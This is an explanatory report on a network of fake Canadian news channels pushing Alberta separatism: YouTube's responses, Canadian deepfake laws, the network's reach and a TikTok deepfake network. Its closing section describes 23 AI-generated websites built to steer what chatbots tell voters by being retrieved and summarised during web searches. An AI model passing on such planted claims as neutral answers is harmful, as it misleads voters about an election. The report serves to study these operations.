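In July 2025, YouTube renamed its monetization policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that it covers mass-produced videos. A channel that breaks the rule can lose all its income from the site, but its videos stay up. YouTube called the update minor and said that such content had never been eligible to earn money.

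The word "inauthentic" is confusing here because Ross and colleagues use it for channels that misrepresent who is speaking or where they are, while YouTube uses it for videos that look as if they came from a template. An impostor who varied the scripts would therefore not break YouTube's rule, though a real Albertan who uploaded the same monologue every day would.

Another provision comes closer to covering impersonation. YouTube expects members of its Partner Program, through which it shares advertising income, "to be who they say they are". A channel that presents a hired voice actor as a reporter seems to violate this provision. But the examples that follow it are about faking engagement and financial fraud, so it is unclear whether YouTube would apply it to an invented reporter.

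The rule on mass production did not stop the Canadian Reporter from making money. About nine months after the change, Pixel Envy found it selling monthly subscriptions on YouTube, a feature that channels lose when YouTube bars them from earning. Ross told CP24 that the updated guidelines were "clearly not enough", and suggested that the channels had hired human presenters partly to get around them.

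YouTube's review process may also have helped the owners. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's most viewed and newest videos, and they judge whether its videos differ enough from one another. A reviewer looking only at the Canadian Reporter would have seen a presenter discussing a different story each time. Much of the copying was between channels, so a reviewer would have had to compare several to notice it.

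YouTube renamed the policy again in July 2026, to "Generic or Repetitive Content". According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), the new guidance bars channels from earning money if they use AI personas that pose as human experts and give advice on subjects such as politics. The company said it had changed only its explanation of the rules. The policy might cover an AI avatar posing as an Albertan analyst, but it would not cover The Canadian Reporter, because that channel's presenter was human.

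### The exemption for thumbnails

YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic AI content since 18 March 2024, when it announced the rule in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024). By the time of the April report, the rule covered videos that make a real person appear to do something they didn't do, alter footage of a real event, or show a realistic scene that never happened, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*. It also covered cloning someone else's voice.

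The same page exempted "production assistance", which included using AI to create a script, title or thumbnail. DFRLab had pointed out this exemption in its July 2025 study of fake Canadian news channels. Ordinary AI narration probably didn't need a label either, according to the video production company MiniMatters's interpretation of the rules in *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*. So a channel that combined an AI-generated script, voice and thumbnail with real news clips arguably had nothing to disclose.

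In May 2026, soon after the Alberta channels closed, YouTube moved the label for realistic AI content from the video's description to directly below the player. It also began to add labels automatically when its systems detected significant realistic AI use that the uploader had not disclosed. As of October 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* still listed thumbnails among the "minor" uses of AI that creators did not have to disclose.

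It is debatable whether YouTube's exemption for minor edits covers a false image of a real politician. The company describes minor edits as mainly aesthetic ones that couldn't mislead a viewer about what happened. A picture of Smith smiling beside a map of an American Alberta is not mainly aesthetic, and it could mislead viewers. YouTube's examples of what uploaders must disclose include a public figure falsely shown stealing something. It would be strange if the same picture needed a label in the video but not in the thumbnail.

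On the other hand, the exemption explicitly mentions thumbnails and makes no exception for politicians, so an uploader could honestly conclude that no disclosure was necessary. An uploader could also argue that the pictures were too obviously artificial to count as realistic. The narrower reading of the exemption fits the page as a whole better, but YouTube has not published an example that shows which reading is correct.

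A stricter rule might not have changed much for viewers, because the label appears with the video and not in the feed. Disclosure also doesn't reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. A label on the thumbnail would be more useful.

The exemption for thumbnails covers only the disclosure of AI use. YouTube applies its Community Guidelines, the general rules on what people may post, to thumbnails as well as videos, so it could have removed a deceptive thumbnail under the spam policy.

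### Finding a politician's face

YouTube also had a tool that searches for AI-made copies of a person's face. On 10 March 2026, six weeks before the April report, the company opened it to a select group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The tool had previously been available to creators who earned money on the site.

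To enrol, a politician submits a video selfie and a government-issued photo ID, and approval can take up to five days, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*. The system then scans newly uploaded videos and shows the politician any matches. The politician can ask for a video's removal, but YouTube decides whether it breaks the privacy guidelines. YouTube warned in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that a match would not guarantee removal and that it would continue to protect parody and satire of world leaders.

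Some politicians could use the tool in 2026, but Smith and Carney may not have been among them. *YouTube Will Alert Civic Leaders and Reporters to Deepfakes*, a summary of press coverage by the aggregator Ground News, lists France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Brazil as the first countries, with worldwide access due by the end of the year. Neither YouTube nor the leaders' offices appear to have said whether Smith or Carney enrolled.

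Even with access, the tool might have missed most of the deepfakes. The network's fake images of Smith and Carney were mainly in thumbnails, and YouTube's announcement describes a search of AI-generated content without mentioning thumbnails. A search for faces also wouldn't find an invented poll read out by an actor.

### The removals

When the April 21 report came out, YouTube told CTV News that it was reviewing the channels and would remove anything that violated its guidelines. The Star reported that some of the channels were still publishing videos about Alberta separatism a week later. Canvassers for the independence petition then had four days left to collect signatures.

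DutchNews.nl reported that YouTube had shut down 30 channels for breaching its Community Guidelines after reviewing the findings, and by 8 May many of the accounts in the CBC's investigation had gone. The closures therefore came between one and two and a half weeks after the review was announced. But the Canadian Reporter had stayed up for about five months after the Canadian Press exposed it.

YouTube has not published the names of the 30 channels. The best evidence about the original 20 comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, the research group behind the study. On its website, the group describes a network of twenty channels and writes that "the YouTube channels were taken down" after reporting by the National Observer and the CBC. If that means all 20, the Canadian Reporter was among them, and about ten of the closed channels were outside the study. Those could have included some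 of the channels on other subjects that Ross and colleagues had set aside, but this is a guess.

There is no public report that any of the 20 has returned, but this is weak evidence that none has, because a returning owner would probably use a new name or an old account bought from somebody else. YouTube forbids owners of terminated channels from using other channels to get around the penalty. It is much better placed than outsiders to detect violations because it can compare account and payment details.

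YouTube has also not said which rule the channels broke. Its statements to the CBC and CTV News repeated the opening line of its spam policy almost word for word. It therefore probably closed the channels for spam, which would have allowed it to act without deciding who was behind the videos, whether their claims were false or whether the thumbnails needed a label.

YouTube has also not disclosed whether the owners kept the channels' earnings. It can withhold the earnings of a channel that breaks its rules and refund advertisers. An owner who loses a channel after a profitable year but keeps the income has a good reason to start another.

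Other removals followed a similar pattern. YouTube suspended most of the 42 fake Canadian news channels while DFRLab was still investigating them in 2025. That December, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) carried a report that YouTube had removed 150 channels after the Guardian contacted it about them. The research group Reset Tech said that some of the 420 problematic channels it had mapped in Europe had made tens or hundreds of similar videos without being removed. In November 2026, YouTube removed 21 more faceless channels after questions from the Dutch programme Pointer.

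These cases show that channels of this kind can get past YouTube's own checks and build large audiences. YouTube probably doesn't act only when journalists call, though the cases give that impression. Its checks had already caught some of the material in the Guardian's case, and journalists don't write about channels that automated checks remove on their first day.

### Google's list of influence operations

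Google, which owns YouTube, regularly reports the coordinated influence operations it has removed. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) covers April to June, when the Alberta channels closed. It lists no campaign about Alberta or secession and none linked to the Netherlands. The only entry linked to Canada concerns 14 channels that supported Canada and criticised the United Kingdom.

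Google doesn't explain what it leaves out, so the omission doesn't show that it concluded the network was not an influence operation. The company may have closed the channels for spam without investigating their political purpose.

The network's size and uncertain origin are weak explanations for the omission, because several entries concern a single channel and Google names no country for many of the campaigns. A profit motive wouldn't automatically have excluded the network either. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2022), an earlier edition of the list, included an operation that the company believed was "financially motivated".

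The omission is still mild evidence against a state-run campaign. Google can see account records that outsiders can't, and in the same three months it reported dozens of operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and other countries. If it had found a foreign government behind the Alberta channels, it would probably have listed them. But Google may not have looked, and it could easily have missed a private political client.

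Google might have reported on the network in its July–September bulletin if an investigation took longer. It released the April–June edition a month after the quarter ended, but does not appear to have published the next one by early December.

### Five requests for YouTube

Ross and colleagues ended their study with four requests for data that could answer their open questions and one for a new feature.

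| Request | What it could reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audience location for suspicious networks | Whether the viewers were in Alberta | Location doesn't show whether a viewer could vote or believed the video |
| Any paid promotion or advertising aimed at particular regions | Whether someone paid to reach Albertans | A campaign can also spread through free recommendations |
| Creation and ownership history of the accounts | Whether the channels had a common owner, and whether anyone bought old accounts | The registered owner may be working for somebody else |
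| Community notes, which let viewers add context to a video | That the "reporter" was a paid actor | Somebody has to find that out first |
| Comment times, account ages and posting patterns, for accredited researchers | Whether the fastest commenters were real fans | Fake accounts can be old and behave normally |

The request about paid promotion could reveal the most about motive, because spending aimed at Alberta would be hard to explain if the operation were purely commercial. Finding no such spending would be less informative.

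Audience location would be the easiest data to release, because YouTube could publish each channel's share of views by country and province without identifying anybody. Ownership history is more sensitive, because releasing it could expose private people to harassment, and a mistake would be serious. But YouTube could disclose how many owners the 20 channels had without naming them.

Community notes would help viewers more than researchers. Ross and colleagues thought the notes could "immediately surface" the use of paid actors, which seems optimistic because somebody had to identify the Canadian Reporter's host first. But once the Canadian Press had done so, a note under every new video could have included the agency's findings.

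YouTube does not appear to have publicly answered any of the five requests. Its published statements are about enforcement, while Ross and colleagues had asked mainly for information. Closing the channels made some of that information harder to get, because outsiders can no longer examine the channels' pages or read the comments on their videos.

The channel owners might be able to supply some of the audience data. YouTube lets creators request audience statistics from their time in the Partner Program even after it ends their monetization agreement, although it is unclear whether this applies once the channel no longer exists. The Dutch owner who told BNR that his channel was only a business could request and publish those figures.

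## Whether Canadian law reaches such deepfakes

YouTube closed the channels under its own rules, and no public evidence shows that a Canadian authority told it to. Alberta banned some political deepfakes on 16 April 2026, five days before the April report came out, and a federal ban followed on 18 June. Both laws protect only certain people, and neither does much to restrict false scripts.

### Alberta's ban

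Alberta's justice minister, Mickey Amery, introduced the ban in Bill 23. According to Biometric Update's *Alberta crafts laws to crack down on deepfake misinformation, exploitation*, Amery argued that people were finding it harder to tell real material from fake, and opposition parties gave the bill tentative support. The ban applies at all times, not only during campaigns, so it was already in force when nobody knew whether Albertans would vote on secession.

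The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's bill, the *Justice Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), adds the ban to the province's election finance law. It defines a deepfake as a depiction, in any medium, of someone on a list of protected people. The depiction must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never happened, and it must depend substantially on technology rather than on a person's ability to impersonate someone. The ban therefore doesn't cover a comedian who imitates Smith's voice, but it may cover someone who clones it with software.

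The list consists of party leaders, ministers, members of the Legislative Assembly, candidates, people competing for a party's leadership or nomination, the chief electoral officer, the election commissioner and election staff.

Making a deepfake is illegal if it would be likely to mislead electors about what the person shown said or did, whatever the maker intended. Publishing one is illegal only if it is likely to mislead electors and the publisher intends it to. Neither rule applies if the person shown has consented.

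Elections Alberta's fact sheet, *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act Summary of Changes* (2026), combines the two rules into a ban on deepfakes "likely or intended to mislead", which makes the rule on publishing sound stricter than it is. Under the bill's wording, someone who shares a fake video of Smith believing it is real has not broken the law.

The chief electoral officer can have a deepfake removed, and the election commissioner can direct whoever made or published it to stop and to destroy it. Breaking the ban carries a penalty of up to $10,000 for an individual and $100,000 for an organisation. Anyone who ignores a direction can face the same penalties for each day they fail to comply. Elections Alberta's press release *Amendments to Provincial Electoral Legislation Now in Force* (2026) also lists daily penalties for the original breach, but the bill and the fact sheet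 do not.

### A thumbnail of Smith and a thumbnail of Carney

Smith is on the list because she leads a party and sits in the legislature. The ban covers still images and has no exemption for thumbnails like YouTube's. It applies to both wholly synthetic pictures and edited photographs, since both depend on technology.

It would be harder to show that the pictures were realistic enough. They were obvious composites, so a reasonable person might not think they depicted anything Smith had done. The Election Commissioner could argue that a thumbnail and its headline together show Smith welcoming a deal that never existed. But the false claim would then be mostly in the headline, and the ban covers depictions. A fake video of Smith announcing the deal would be a much easier case.

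Timing would also have limited any action. The network had been publishing for almost a year before the ban, and laws don't normally apply retroactively. It is unclear whether leaving an old thumbnail online counts as publishing it. Some thumbnails would have been new, though, because at its average pace the network would have published about 65 videos in the five days between the start of the ban and the April report.

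Carney is probably not protected. He could be on the list only as a "Minister" or a "leader of a political party". In a provincial law, "Minister" would ordinarily mean a member of the provincial cabinet. The same law, the Government of Alberta's *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act* (2024), as it stood in June 2024, defines a political party as an organisation that endorses candidates, and a candidate as someone standing for the provincial legislature or in Alberta's elections for Senate nominees. The federal Liberals don't run candidates for the legislature.

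A lawyer could argue that the ban covers Carney. The law uses "registered party" for parties on Elections Alberta's register, but the ban uses the wider term "political party". The lawyer could say that the wider term must have been meant to include someone else, and that Carney leads a political party in the everyday sense. But it could just as easily have been meant for a new Alberta party that hasn't registered yet.

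Elections Alberta's descriptions also favour the narrower reading. Its *Parties* describes a political party as aiming to elect members of the Legislative Assembly, and its *Deepfakes and Public Confidence* refers to deepfakes of "specific individuals in Alberta". A convincing fake of Carney in front of a map would therefore probably not break Alberta's law, though the same picture of Smith might.

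### False scripts and foreign owners

The ban doesn't cover the invented poll in the Canadian Reporter's most popular video, because the poll doesn't depict anybody. It probably doesn't cover the Canadian Zone video about a press conference that Smith apparently never held, either. The narrator attributed words and actions to her, but describing someone's conduct isn't the same as depicting it realistically. An AI voice makes no difference unless it imitates somebody on the list.

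This leaves most of the network's lies untouched, but for a good reason. A ban on false political statements would require officials to decide during a campaign what is true, including on disputed subjects such as what Alberta loses through equalization. It is usually much easier to establish that Smith didn't say something.

Another part of the election finance law deals more directly with the network's main deception, which was about who was speaking. It requires anyone outside the parties who sponsors referendum advertising to identify themselves in the ad. It is doubtful that this rule applied to the network, because ordinary YouTube uploads may not count as advertising and the cabinet didn't make the secession question official until 28 May, after the channels had closed.

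The owners are in the Netherlands, and Bill 23 contains no clause about conduct outside Alberta. A court might still find that a video about Alberta, published to Albertans, had enough connection with the province for the bill to apply. The commissioner would then have to collect any fine from someone in the Netherlands, and countries don't normally collect each other's fines without an agreement.

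A profit motive could also help an owner's defence. He could say that he wanted advertising money and never intended to mislead electors, particularly if much of his audience was in the United States. That wouldn't be a defence to making a deepfake, where intent is irrelevant, so making one would be easier to prove than publishing one. But he would have made it in the Netherlands, and only the publishing reached Alberta, so the making has a weaker connection to the province.

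The penalties would be large enough to matter if Alberta could collect them. The basic $10,000 penalty is more than the average smaller channel on the network could have earned in a year, even at the highest estimate of advertising rates. The owner of the Canadian Reporter could more easily have absorbed it as a business expense, but after ten days of ignoring a direction, the owner would have owed more than the highest estimate of the channel's annual income.

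Removal is more practical, because YouTube can take down a thumbnail wherever the owner lives. But the bill sets no penalty for a platform that refuses, and The Globe and Mail described the chief electoral officer's power as a power to request removal. The commissioner can issue directions that carry penalties, but only to someone the commissioner has reason to believe broke the ban. A platform that hosts a deepfake without intending to mislead anyone hasn't broken the ban.

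### The Information Integrity Unit

Elections Alberta was not ready to enforce the ban when it began. On 29 April the agency said it would be "developing processes" for the ban. The Globe and Mail reported that the agency started an Information Integrity Unit on 1 June to do the work, while also preparing for the referendum and a general election. Bill 23 set no deadline for starting such a unit, but by then the ban had been in force for six and a half weeks and YouTube had already closed the channels. Elections Alberta did not say how many people were in the unit.

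There appears to be no public report that the unit had a deepfake removed, or that anyone paid a penalty, before the vote on 19 October. Elections Alberta's known warnings from that period were about other kinds of deception. *Elections Alberta Identifies "spoof" List of Electors Website with Fake Data* (Elections Alberta, 2026) warned on 9 July of a site whose address differed from the agency's own by a single dot. The site generated fictitious names, addresses and "elector ID" numbers, apparently to exploit worries about a real misuse of the voters' list. According to CP24's *Elections Alberta responds to concerns about misinformation over online voting tool* (2026), the agency responded in August to false claims about its online registration tool and explained that nobody could use it to delete a voter's information. It is not clear whether the new unit handled either case.

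Deepfakes continued to circulate in the meantime. On 7 October, MobileSyrup's *AI-generated content like deepfakes being used to push Alberta separatism* (2026) reported that thousands of people had seen memes and videos calling for Alberta to leave Canada. Some of these may have been legal, since a deepfake can promote separatism without depicting anyone on the list.

The unit may have settled some cases privately with platforms. Elections Alberta's *News Releases* includes an annual report on complaints and investigations, published on 1 December, but it covers 2025–2026, which presumably ended in March, before the ban existed. The next report should give a better idea of whether anyone used the new powers.

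### The federal ban

The federal government introduced its own election bill on 26 March 2026. The bill would ban deepfakes of candidates that were meant to mislead and make many election protections apply all year, as paNOW's *Election bill takes aim at deepfakes, long ballots, threats to nomination contests* (2026) reported. It became law as the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June.

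Canada already had an offence of impersonating a politician, but it applied only to people who falsely presented themselves, or someone else, as that politician. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* explained that the offence didn't cover manipulated images and recordings, because someone who makes a deepfake of Carney doesn't claim to be Carney. Many deepfakes of Carney appeared on Facebook, including one in which he seemed to call for a ban on cars.

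The new offence in the *Canada Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2026) covers leaders of federal parties, candidates, people seeking to become candidates or leaders, and election officials. That includes Carney but not Smith, who leads a provincial party.

| | Alberta's ban | Federal ban |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 16 April 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Smith | Protected | Not protected |
| Carney | Probably not protected | Protected |
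| Intent to mislead | Required for publishing but not for making | Required for both |
| Parody and satire | No exemption | Exempt if the accused can show that this was plainly the purpose |
| Acts committed abroad | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Maximum administrative penalty | $10,000 for a person, $100,000 for an organisation | $25,000 for a person, $100,000 for an organisation |

The federal penalties and the rule on acts abroad come from a government backgrounder on the bill, Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026). The previous maximum penalty for an individual was $1,500. The backgrounder also describes clearer powers for the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who investigates offences, to share information with other countries. That could help identify an owner in the Netherlands, though collecting a penalty there might be no easier for the federal government than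 for Alberta.

Federal law might apply more readily to the Carney thumbnails than Alberta's law does to the Smith ones. It covers an image "likely to be mistaken for an image of" the politician, whether or not viewers would believe that he did what it shows. An AI-made portrait of an aghast Carney could therefore qualify even if the map behind him was absurd. But if the maker had pasted a real photograph of Carney onto the map, viewers would not be mistaken about whose picture it was, and the offence might not apply. Nobody has established which method the network used.

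The intent requirement is also wider than Alberta's. The offence requires an intent to mislead but does not specify electors, so an owner who wanted Americans to believe a picture and click on it could still meet the test. All of this is hypothetical for the network, because YouTube had closed its channels before the ban took effect.

The same act makes it illegal to knowingly spread false information about election activities or the voting process in order to disrupt an election or affect its results. This would cover a false polling date in a federal election but not an invented poll about statehood, and Alberta's referendum was not a federal election anyway.

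### The missing exemption for satire

Elections Alberta said in its April press release, "There is no exception for satire." One objection is that political satire often attributes invented words to real politicians. The exception for consent does little to help satirists, because a politician is unlikely to approve a video that ridicules them.

One reply is that Alberta doesn't need an exemption, because an obvious joke isn't realistic enough to be a deepfake under the law and isn't likely to mislead anyone. The separatists' music video of Carney as a crowned king would be legal on those grounds even if he were on Alberta's list.

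That works for crowns but less well for deadpan satire, which can depend on the audience believing it for a few seconds. Suppose a comedian makes a realistic video in which Smith announces that Alberta will lease Banff National Park to Florida, and the joke only becomes clear at the end. Somebody else then reposts only the first ten seconds, and some viewers never see the rest. The comedian might not have intended to mislead electors, but the rule on making deepfakes doesn't require that intent. A court would probably consider the whole video and be lenient, but the comedian can't be sure of that beforehand.

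An exemption also has a drawback, because people who make misleading videos can call them satire. Noah Morris, the Dutch maker of faceless channels, described his political videos as commentary and satire. The federal law addresses this by requiring the accused to show that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire. The operator of a channel that looked like a news outlet and gave no sign of joking would struggle to show this, while the comedian with the Banff video would have a reasonable chance.

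Alberta could have copied that wording. The Government of Alberta's *Improving democratic processes and protections* justifies the ban by arguing that deepfakes make it harder to tell whether online content is authentic. That is a reason to ban deceptive material, but not to leave satirists without a defence.

A broad ban on deepfakes could also catch a lot of harmless material. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, found that most deepfakes in their sample of social media posts were benign or unrelated to politics, and that harmful ones accounted for only 0.12% of views on X. These figures are from a federal election and may not hold for Alberta's referendum.

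### Stolen faces

A second case, from the autumn of 2026, exposed a larger gap in both laws. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) described a network of 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, that used deepfakes of real social media influencers to talk about Canadian politics. Between 7 August and 4 November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays. Most were about Canada, and the trade war with the United States was the main subject.

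In June an American influencer, Ashley Hetherington, posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven used 21 seconds of it to make her appear to discuss job losses, tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The people behind the accounts replaced her voice with an AI-generated one, redrew her lips to match and looped the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. Steel compared the two versions and found that the hair and eyes matched closely but the mouth did not.

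Another account used a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh to make six videos with different scripts. In one he seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States.

The videos made from real creators' footage were much more convincing than a picture of Smith in front of a map, and TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of them. They would probably pass Alberta's test of realism easily, but the province's law doesn't apply because Hetherington and Jikh are not on its list of protected people. They are not on the federal list either. The Alberta network's thumbnails did show a protected person, but they might not have been realistic enough for the law to apply.

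Canadian commentators had the same experience. Cole Bennett, who has hundreds of thousands of followers, was posting about Alberta's referendum in October when some of them sent him videos in which he appeared to say things he had never said. Bennett pointed out that people were researching the vote at the time (Serapio, 2026, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*). If he had been seeking a party's nomination for the legislature, Alberta's ban would have protected him. But his followers may trust his opinion on the referendum more than they trust most candidates' opinions, so a fake of him could mislead just as many voters.

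One reason to keep the list short is that protecting everyone's likeness would involve Elections Alberta in disputes that have nothing to do with voting. The legislature could avoid that by covering anyone whose likeness somebody uses to mislead electors about a vote. That would include Bennett, and it would have included Hetherington if the Raven video had appeared before the vote instead of six days after it. It would also make the missing exemption for satire more of a problem, since many more people could complain.

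A longer list wouldn't have made it easier to reach the accounts' owners, who Steel concluded were almost certainly outside North America. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China, which is a lead but doesn't establish who ran them. The study found no visible way for the accounts to make money and could not determine their purpose.

All the accounts were still active on 11 November. On 13 November, the day after the study came out, TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

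Bill C-16 makes it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes of anyone without their consent, but it doesn't cover political deepfakes. Antunes reported in *New law bars distribution of non-consensual deepfake imagery* that the bill had received royal assent. The Safe Social Media Act was still in committee in mid-November.

The closest match is the House of Commons of Canada's *Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act* (2026), a private member's bill that had its first reading on 6 May and does not appear to have become law. Its preamble calls existing protection against deepfakes inadequate and refers to the unauthorised "use or manipulation" of a person's appearance or voice to create false representations. That could describe what happened to Bennett. It might even describe what happened to the Calgary voice actor whose audition tape appeared on one of the Alberta channels, although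 his footage was genuine.

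## How many people the videos reached and whether they changed opinion

Both deepfake bans are based on the assumption that fake material can mislead voters. The main evidence that the Alberta network reached any voters is its nearly 40 million views, but that total doesn't show how many people watched the videos, where they lived or whether they changed their minds.

### Views and viewers

The view total covers 4,474 videos over about eleven months. A person who watched 30 of them added 30 views, and someone who left after a minute counted as much as someone who stayed to the end. Ross and colleagues put the total at "nearly" 40 million, and a week later the Star put it at over 40 million, but the difference is too small to matter.

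Alberta has about 2.9 million electors, so the views come to nearly 14 for each of them. The network may have reached fewer Albertans than this average suggests, because a few devoted viewers can produce a large share of a channel's views and an unknown share of the audience lived elsewhere. The table shows how many Albertans would have watched under different assumptions. Nobody outside YouTube and the channels' owners knows which assumptions are closest to the truth.

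| Share of views from Alberta | If each viewer played 10 videos | If each viewer played 100 videos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200,000 people | 20,000 people |
| 25% | 1 million people | 100,000 people |
| 50% | 2 million people | 200,000 people |

The 40 million views could have come from a number of people equal to less than 1% of Alberta's electors or to more than two thirds of them.

The network's most popular video had 710,000 views, so at most about that many people heard its announcement of six new American states on YouTube. Some of them had probably left before the invented poll came up 50 seconds later. More than 49,100 accounts commented on the network's videos, so the network's total audience was at least in the tens of thousands, unless most of those accounts were fake or belonged to the same people.

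### Where the viewers lived

The only public evidence of where viewers live comes from the comments. Ross and colleagues found 491 accounts, under 1% of all commenters, that had mentioned a place. Most named somewhere in the United States, and smaller shares named Alberta or the rest of Canada. The researchers called this evidence only "suggestive" because the sample was small, commenters can lie about where they live, and comments are a poor substitute for YouTube's audience data.

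The small sample is the least serious of these problems. A random sample of 491 viewers would have had a margin of error of only about 4.4 percentage points, but these 491 people chose both to comment and to mention a place. An American who comments on a video about Alberta has a particular reason to write "greetings from Texas", while an Albertan may see no need to say where they are.

If 7,000 of 10,000 commenters were Canadian and 3,000 were American, and 1% of the Canadians and 3% of the Americans mentioned where they live, there would be 70 Canadian mentions and 90 American ones. Most of the stated locations would be American even though most of the commenters were Canadian. Albertans could also be more likely than Americans to mention where they live, if they want to show that they're local when they criticize Ottawa. The comments are decent evidence that some Americans watched, but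 they can't show that Americans were the majority.

The April study also included a survey, but it provides little evidence of the videos' reach or effect. In February 2026, the Media Ecosystem Observatory asked 1,479 Canadian adults, 186 of them in Alberta, whose views it was important to consider when discussing secession. Ross and colleagues cite the results as showing that Albertan voices matter most on the subject. If so, a foreign channel gains a lot by pretending to be Albertan. The question wasn't about the videos, and the survey was too small to learn much about their viewers. If one Albertan in twenty had watched the network's videos, only about nine of the 186 would have been viewers.

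### The comparison with Tenet Media

Ross and colleagues' figure of 15 million YouTube views for Tenet Media, the Russian-funded outlet, is about right. The U.S. Department of Justice reported more than 16 million views on nearly 2,000 videos since about November 2023, and Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) noted that this matched the channel's public statistics.

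The network got two and a half times as many views as Tenet, but it also had more than twice as many videos. It averaged about 8,900 views per video, compared with about 8,000 for Tenet. The network had 20 channels and Tenet had one, so a typical channel in the network got far fewer views than Tenet's. Only the Canadian Reporter, with over 15 million views, got about as many.

Counting only YouTube also leaves out much of Tenet's audience, because the company posted on TikTok, Instagram and X too. CDMRN's *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (2024) traced one Tenet video that called Canada a "communist hellhole". The video had 29,000 views on YouTube and 27,600 on the video site Rumble, and a segment of it had 79,100 on X. YouTube accounted for about a fifth of the total. One video may not be typical, and each site counts views differently, but the 16 million figure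 understates Tenet's reach. The Alberta channels may also have had audiences on other sites, which the April study didn't cover.

A larger difference is that Tenet's commentators were better known. About a quarter of Canadians could identify at least one of them from a photograph, while few would have recognised the Canadian Reporter's host. Viewers are probably more likely to change their minds for a commentator they have trusted for years than for a stranger reading a script, even if both videos get 8,000 views. But some Canadians may have known the commentators from somewhere other than Tenet, so the figure measures the commentators' fame rather than the outlet's influence.

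CDMRN classified the Tenet case as moderate because of the money behind it, the influencers' reach and the Russians' hidden editorial control. It did not treat Tenet's view count as the main reason for concern, and wrote that the outlet "did not produce highly engaging content". Comparing views shows that the network was big enough to notice, but not that it was two and a half times as influential as Tenet.

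The Tenet case also suggests that news of a network's exposure may not reach the people who watched it. CDMRN found that the Canadians most familiar with Tenet's commentators had not necessarily heard about the Russian funding, and that those who had heard about it were not the commentators' followers. Many regular viewers of the Alberta channels may likewise have noticed that the channel had disappeared without ever learning that the "reporter" was an actor in Pennsylvania.

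### The wider argument online

The network was part of a debate conducted mostly by real people. *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 September, about five weeks before the vote, examined that debate on five platforms from January 2025. It found that 114 accounts had received roughly half of all engagement, which generally means likes, comments and shares.

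Of those accounts, 66 argued for independence, 29 argued for staying in Canada and 19 took no side. The independence accounts received about 80% of the engagement on relevant posts, and the remain accounts received about 10%. There were 2.3 times as many independence accounts as remain accounts, but most of the gap came from engagement per account, which was about three and a half times as high on average for independence accounts.

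In the October vote, Albertans chose staying in Canada over starting the separation process by three to one. Anyone who judged opinion in Alberta by what was popular online would have been badly wrong, even if they had never seen the fake channels. Secession was probably more popular online than at the polls because a person can post, like and share many times but vote only once. Supporters also had more reason to make their case online because no elected party was campaigning for secession.

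On Facebook, the groups for independence had more members, but the typical group for staying in Canada got more engagement.

The subject itself also attracted attention. Canadian accounts that posted about Alberta's independence received 1.7 times as much engagement as Canadian accounts that discussed other political subjects. For American accounts the figure was 2.4, and for the most influential accounts it was 3.8. The last figure is probably inflated, because accounts got into that group by doing well on this subject. Even 1.7 times the engagement would have given a content farm with no interest in Alberta a good reason to make videos about it.

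Real campaigners were also using more AI-made images. The share of pro-independence posts on X with such images grew 3.5-fold after January 2025, and they made up nearly a third of the images shared in some Facebook groups. The X figure shows growth, not how common the images were, and it covers all AI-made images, not only deepfakes. Because real campaigners used them too, an AI-made picture was by the autumn a weak clue that an account was foreign or fake.

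The researchers found no evidence in the public online debate that the United States or Russia was running a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign to influence opinion on secession. They did find open American involvement, which rose sharply in late August during the trade war. Their conclusion covered only those two countries and what was visible at the time. The 293 accounts with stolen faces were already posting by then, but they were discovered later and their owners remain unknown, so they don't contradict that conclusion.

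### Websites written for chatbots

Another operation may have reached voters without drawing many views. In early September, Rory White of Canada's National Observer reported on 23 AI-generated websites that promoted separatism. Gilmore (2026), in *A US-linked network of fake websites is promoting Alberta separatism*, writes that they were aimed at farmers, young people, veterans, mothers and oil workers, but written to influence what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell those people.

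This could happen in two ways. A company might collect the pages as training text for a new model, which would take months, and the 23 websites would make up a tiny share of that text. Or a chatbot might search the web when somebody asks a question, find one of the pages and summarise it. The second way is much faster and works best when few other pages answer the same question. For example, a site written for Albertan veterans might be the closest match to a question about what would happen to veterans' pensions after secession.

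If that happened, the site could influence a chatbot's answer without any person visiting it, as long as the chatbot's search tool read the page. The person who asked would see a neutral-sounding paragraph and might never open the source. View counts give a rough idea of a YouTube channel's popularity, but they would be useless for measuring this effect.

Nobody knows whether any chatbot repeated the sites' claims to a voter. *Alberta's Referendum, Online* found that tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview gave unpredictable and conflicting answers about half the time to questions about the possible consequences of separation. This suggests that the tools had no settled answer for false information to replace. It doesn't show that the websites caused the inconsistency, because language models often vary their answers and the terms an independent Alberta would negotiate are unknown.

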